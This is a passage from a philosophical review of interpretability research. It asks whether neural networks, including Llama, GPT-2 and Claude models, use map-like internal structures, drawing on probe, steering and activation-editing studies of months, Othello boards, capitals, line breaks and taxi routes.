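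But the latent variable may not be the one we assume. A model trained on writing mostly from the northern hemisphere will place "ski" near "December" for everyone, although Australia's ski season is in the middle of the year. And if enough people wrote about an imaginary country, always mentioning neighbouring towns together, the same mathematics would give those towns decodable coordinates. That pattern would come from a layout the writers had imagined. So the geometry shows that something with a certain structure shaped the text, but we have to find out separately whether it was the world, a local point of view or a story.

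In pre-training, matching the text reduces a model's loss. If Poland moved its capital and nobody wrote about it, a model that matched the new facts would predict text slightly worse than one that still treated Warsaw as the capital. On an account like Shea's, this favours reading the model's states as a map of the text wherever the text and the world disagree. Where they agree, as they do about the order of the months, the training history alone gives little reason to choose between reading the states as a map of the text and reading them as a map of the world.

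Later training can change why a representation persists. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and selection later favoured them for flight. Similarly, a circular representation of the months that arose because it helped to predict words could persist because it helps an agent book a train for the right date. Its accuracy about the calendar would then help to explain why it lasted. But this could happen only if the model used the circle to work out the date. The co-occurrence statistics don't guarantee that, since they would produce the same circle in a model that never used it.

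## Whether neural networks use their map-like structure

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, represents the months in a circle, but it apparently doesn't find the month four months after June by moving a third of the way round that circle. Sheridan Feucht and others found that the model treats June as 6, adds 4 and gets 10, using internal states that it also uses for ordinary addition. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on their work.

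### What a probe shows

A probe would find the circle in either case, because it can read information that nothing else in the network reads. Imagine a tiny network that judges whether a word is long. One of its units holds the number of letters in the word and another holds the number of vowels. The network answers "long" when

1 × letters + 0 × vowels − 5.5

is above zero. For "banana", with six letters and three vowels, the result is 0.5. A probe could read the number of vowels perfectly from the second unit. But if we change that unit from 3 to 0, the result is still 0.5, whereas if we change the first unit from 6 to 4, it falls to −1.5.

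Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, notes that a network's structure may correlate with its behaviour without causing it, as a barometer's reading correlates with a storm. To show that the structure explains the behaviour, researchers must show that a different structure would have led to different behaviour, and the best way to do this is to change the structure. The same kind of evidence is needed to test Shea's two conditions for an exploited correspondence, which are that the system is sensitive to the relations and that its success depends on the match.

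### Editing an Othello board

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether the network that had learned Othello from written records of moves used its internal representation of the board to predict moves. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They then altered the activations until a probe's reading of a square changed, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was probably not just recalling games from its training.

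These probes had a hidden layer of their own, so they might have worked out the colour of a disc instead of reading it from the network. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, work well if they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn, and no weighted sum can compute a condition of that form. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's moves by adding a vector to its activations.

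Both experiments show that the network's moves depend on its states for single squares. But the network might have 64 separate indicators, one for each square, much as Artiga's cricket has a cell for ultrasound. The edits do not show that the network uses any relation among those states, such as how close the states for neighbouring squares are to each other.

### From a country to its capital

Suppose a model's state is (1, 2) for Poland, (1, 5) for Warsaw, (4, 2) for China and (4, 5) for Beijing. Adding (0, 3) to the state for either country then gives the state for its capital. This difference between the states is a relation between vehicles that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

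Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that the small language model GPT-2 Medium sometimes works in roughly this way. Each layer of the model adds vectors to a running total, and researchers can convert the total at any layer into a ranking of possible next words. When the model names the capital of Poland, "Poland" leads the ranking at layer 18, and then the next layer adds a vector that puts "Warsaw" first. Merullo and colleagues copied this vector and gave the model a meaningless string of words that included "China". When they replaced part of what six late layers would have added with the copied vector, "Beijing" rose to the top of the ranking.

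Merullo and colleagues repeated this with 248 countries and territories. The correct capital typically rose from about tenth place to third, and came first 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. They think this is because the model had not learned a strong link between some countries and their capitals. Occasionally the model produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

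A single vector can work for many countries only if each capital lies in roughly the same direction from its country, so the successes are evidence that the model is sensitive to a relation among its states. The failures show that this holds for only some countries. For the others, the model may lack the correspondence, or it may find capitals in another way. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of the mechanism for relations in which one item can be paired with several others.

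### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to keep count of the characters on each line. In one prompt, each line can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

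Character counts lie along a twisting curve in the model's activations that needs about six dimensions, even though a linear probe can read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). When the researchers removed the part of the activations that contains the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break should come next. They could also make the model keep or break the line by replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average state for another count.

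The model has a second curve for the width of the line. Some of its attention heads, which are components that relate one point in the text to earlier points, compare the two curves by rotating one until it lines up with the other. An invented version in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose that a count of *i* characters is a point on a circle at 2*i* degrees, and a line width of *k* is a point at 2*k* degrees. If the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two points is

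cos(2(*k* − *i*) − 10)

with the angle in degrees. This is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the counts and widths were single numbers instead, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 on a line of 50 would give 2,250, and a count of 60 on a line of 100 would give 6,000, although the second line has much more room.

In the real model, several heads rotate the curve by different amounts. A single head responds in nearly the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output differs between the two.

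Of these studies, this one provides the best evidence that a language model uses relations among its states. A single rotation works for every line width only because the points on the two curves are arranged in matching ways. Shuffling the states for the counts would make the head line up the wrong points, whereas Artiga's light-sensitive cell could still work after such a shuffle.

The need for a curve also resembles an example in Rabiza's paper. A network needs two hidden units to separate numbers near zero from numbers far away on both sides, because with one unit its output can only rise or only fall as the number grows. Rabiza calls this kind of explanation non-causal because it relies on what is mathematically possible. But adding a unit would change what the network can do, so the structure is also causally relevant by Woodward's test.

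Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the counting without editing any activations. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which programmers' records of code changes use as a marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt while keeping the line the same length, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The researchers compare the result to a visual illusion. If they are right that "@@" distorts the model's estimate of the line's length, the model failed because it misrepresented that length.

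### Steering along a curve

If a model's states for the months lie on a circle, the straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month. A path along the circle passes through February, March and the other months in between, in order. Researchers often try to steer a model's behaviour by moving its activations in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

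The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They calculated the model's average activation for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They then replaced the model's activations with 50 points along the curve or along a straight line, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Following the curve usually moved the probability steadily from one answer to its neighbour. Following the straight line made it jump between distant answers, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any word of the right kind. The table shows how far the resulting probabilities deviated from the pattern of the model's normal answers, where 0 means no deviation.

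| Task | Following the curve | Following a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also searched for activations that would make the answers change in a natural order. The paths they found bent much like the curve, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar contrast when they gave a smaller Llama model long lists of random numbers. The model's predictions came to match the average and spread of the numbers. When the researchers moved the model's states in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700, the predictions around 500 became far too spread out. Moving the states along the curve kept the spread much closer to the right value.

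These experiments show that the curve matters for control, but they provide weaker evidence that a model uses relations among its states than the character-counting study does. Wurgaft and colleagues changed activations at layer 28 of 32, close to the model's output, and acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly. A smooth process turns neighbouring states into similar answers without comparing any two states. In Shea's terms, the states could be organized signals, as when a brighter lantern signals a larger army. This also fits the finding about June and October, in which the model computes the answer using states for numbers in its middle layers, and the circle near the end affects which month it names.

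### Whether a closer match helps

None of these experiments tests whether the model does better when the match is closer, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski predict. Todd and colleagues come nearer to testing this. When Llama 3.1 8B adds a number of months to a given month, it is always right if the sum stays within 12, as with four months after June, but it makes many mistakes with longer intervals. Its internal states for numbers form rough circles, including one on which 3, 13 and 23 should all share a point. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the correct answers and another only to bring its internal states closer to their ideal positions, with no feedback on its answers.

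They did the same for line breaks. Llama's states for the number of characters on a line lie roughly on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, so the ideal positions are points on a perfect helix. They also tested inserting the improved states from the trained copies into the original model.

| Version of the model | Correct answers about months | Average line-break error, in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
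|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on internal geometry | 73.3% | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Original with improved geometry inserted | 37.3% | 12.9 | – |

In the months task, training on the geometry alone helped about as much as training on the answers, and it also helped considerably in the line-break task. This result would support Gładziejewski and Miłkowski if the training had changed only the geometry, but it changed other things in the model too. When the researchers changed only the geometry, the model hardly improved. In Woodward's terms, the training affected success by routes that bypassed the match. The copy trained on answers also made smaller line-break errors than the copy trained on geometry, even though its states fitted the helix less well.

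This does not mean that the model ignores the helix. When Todd and colleagues removed the three dimensions that contain it, line-break errors rose sharply, whereas removing three random dimensions made little difference. The rest of the model may have adjusted to the untidy helix, so that it cannot benefit from a neater one without further training. Or a perfect helix may be the wrong standard. Shea looks for the correspondence whose closeness most affects success, which may not be the one that looks neatest to a researcher.

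### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks trained to predict taxi routes through Manhattan had also learned its street map. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. The most accurate network, which was trained on random routes, predicted legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the map implied by its routes, they found many connections that do not exist. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that its model of the city was incoherent.

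Their conclusion was about a map they had inferred from behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found a much better map. They could read from the activations which of 4,516 intersections the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the encoded position to place the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move went straight to the destination in at least one trial.

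The network also encodes streets. When the researchers inserted the state for one intersection and supplied a move, the state for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. These links between states do the same job as the wires in the ticket machine. A separate set of states encodes the direction of the destination. Without them, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

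Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to errors in the network's estimate of the taxi's location. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for the right intersection can be outweighed by noise that resembles the signal for another. This happened mostly on long rides, when the taxi was still far from its destination. Such rides were rare in training, where the destination was 9 moves away at the start, compared with a median of 32 in the test. The network had a usable map but misplaced the taxi on it, much as Robinson's mice misjudged their own position when they licked too early.

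The researchers confirmed this by both degrading the signal and cleaning it up. When they weakened it and added noise on rides where the next move had been legal, illegal moves appeared, and became more likely the further the encoded position was from the true one. When they removed the noise from rides that had gone wrong, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. This is better evidence that success depends on the degree of match than any of the mouse experiments, but it concerns the taxi's position, not the arrangement of the streets. To test the arrangement, researchers would have to alter the links between intersections and see whether the routes got worse in proportion.

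Many errors about position did not lead to illegal turns. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar states, so when the network confused two of them, its next turn was usually still legal. We would expect this from Dalla Riva's account of perception, since the lost distinctions mostly don't affect the next move.

Vafa and colleagues had also tested pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. Any continuation of one route should also be possible for the other, but the network often treated them differently. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, including 94 that failed the test, and found that the activations encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair. The failures came later, as the rides became long and unusual. The network's map was therefore more accurate than its routes suggested, though Vafa and colleagues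 were right that the network couldn't be relied on when conditions changed.

The taxi network would also suit the other half of the test, in which the world changes but the internal map stays the same. Researchers could close a street on the map they use to score the routes, and the network, unlike the mice, could not detect the change.

### Planetary orbits

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. These predictions did not follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best fit its predictions differed from one set of solar systems to another.

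Predicting an orbit doesn't require Newton's law, however. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that has identified a planet's ellipse can predict where the planet goes next. Training on orbits alone therefore does little to make a network represent forces. The taxi study also suggests caution, because a network may encode a quantity but fail to use it in an unfamiliar task. But the failure does show that what the network had learned about orbits helped little in working out forces.

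### When a network implements a model

Researchers who claim that a network uses a map or carries out a sum need a standard for deciding whether it really does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose one. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the network have the effects that the model predicts, once we translate from one to the other. If *i* is a change to the network and *i*′ is the corresponding change to the model, then

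translation(network after *i*) = model after *i*′

One of their examples is a puzzle with two pairs of pictures. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural model of the solution has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares them. Suppose a network sees two squares, then a cat and a dog, and answers no. Researchers then run it on another puzzle, in which the second pair is two cats, and copy the activations that are supposed to represent whether the second pair matches into its run on the first puzzle. The model predicts that the answer will change to yes. If every such swap has the predicted result, the network implements the model.

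In earlier work, Geiger and others found that a trained network implemented this model, but the model's variables did not correspond to separate groups of neurons. The researchers found the variables only after rotating the space of activations, which allowed each variable to be a pattern spread over many neurons.

Once translations are allowed, it is hard to say which ones should be ruled out. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is acceptable, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for solving it. A complicated enough translation can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. This is Newman's problem again, with the translation in place of the contrived "partnership" among pebbles. Requiring the network's states to respond correctly to interventions does not by itself solve the problem, because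 the translation also determines which changes to the network count as interventions.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and grant that the network implements all these algorithms, but they argue that only some of them explain its behaviour. If the network really compares pairs, it should also solve a puzzle that uses arrows instead of animals, whereas a translation contrived to fit the old puzzles gives no reason to expect this. In practice, researchers often allow only simple translations such as rotations. Wurgaft and colleagues instead suggest using only coordinates along curves that fit the network's naturally occurring activations. Both restrictions are sensible, but neither follows from the definition of causal abstraction. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has a similar limit, because extracting a model from an agent does not show that the agent uses one.

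Implementing an algorithm is also not quite the same as representing something. Geiger and colleagues adopt a test from earlier work by Harding, on which a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last condition is hard to apply. Suppose the network treats a cat and a fox as the same and gives the wrong answer. We could say that it compares pairs and has misrepresented this one, or that it has perfectly implemented a slightly different algorithm in which cats and foxes match. Every swap would come out as the second algorithm predicts, so causal abstraction on its own favours the description without an error. We might prefer the first description because the network belongs to a larger system that treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. This reason is close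 to the teleosemantic view, since it relies on what feedback would preserve.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, separate three questions: what interpretation we assign to a network's vectors, whether the vectors stand for anything, and what makes them do so. They answer the first in detail and leave the other two open. A researcher who labels a direction in the activations "June" has also answered only the first. Beckmann and colleagues go further and suggest that the taxi network meets Shea's conditions for representing the world, citing their edits to its position as evidence that it exploits the map. Those edits show that the network uses single states. Their test of the links between intersections is more relevant to whether the network uses the relations among those states.

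The table compares the studies on the three points that matter for Shea's account.

| Study | Do the states correspond to the world or the task? | What is the processing sensitive to? | Does success depend on the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello network | Yes, square by square | Single states | Partly: editing a square changes which moves the network makes |
| Capitals (Merullo and colleagues) | For some countries | Relations, where the vector works | Not tested |
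| Character counts (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes | Relations between two curves | Partly: disrupting the count disrupts line breaks |
| Steering (Wurgaft and colleagues; Sarfati and colleagues) | Yes | Single states; relations unclear | Not tested |
| Months and line breaks (Todd and colleagues) | Roughly | Single states, at least for line breaks | Removing the helix does harm, but a neater geometry alone hardly helps |
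| Taxi routes (Beckmann and colleagues) | Yes, for intersections and most streets | Single states, and probably links between them | Yes for the taxi's position; not tested for the streets |
| Planetary orbits | No sign of Newton's law | Not tested | Prediction succeeds without the law |
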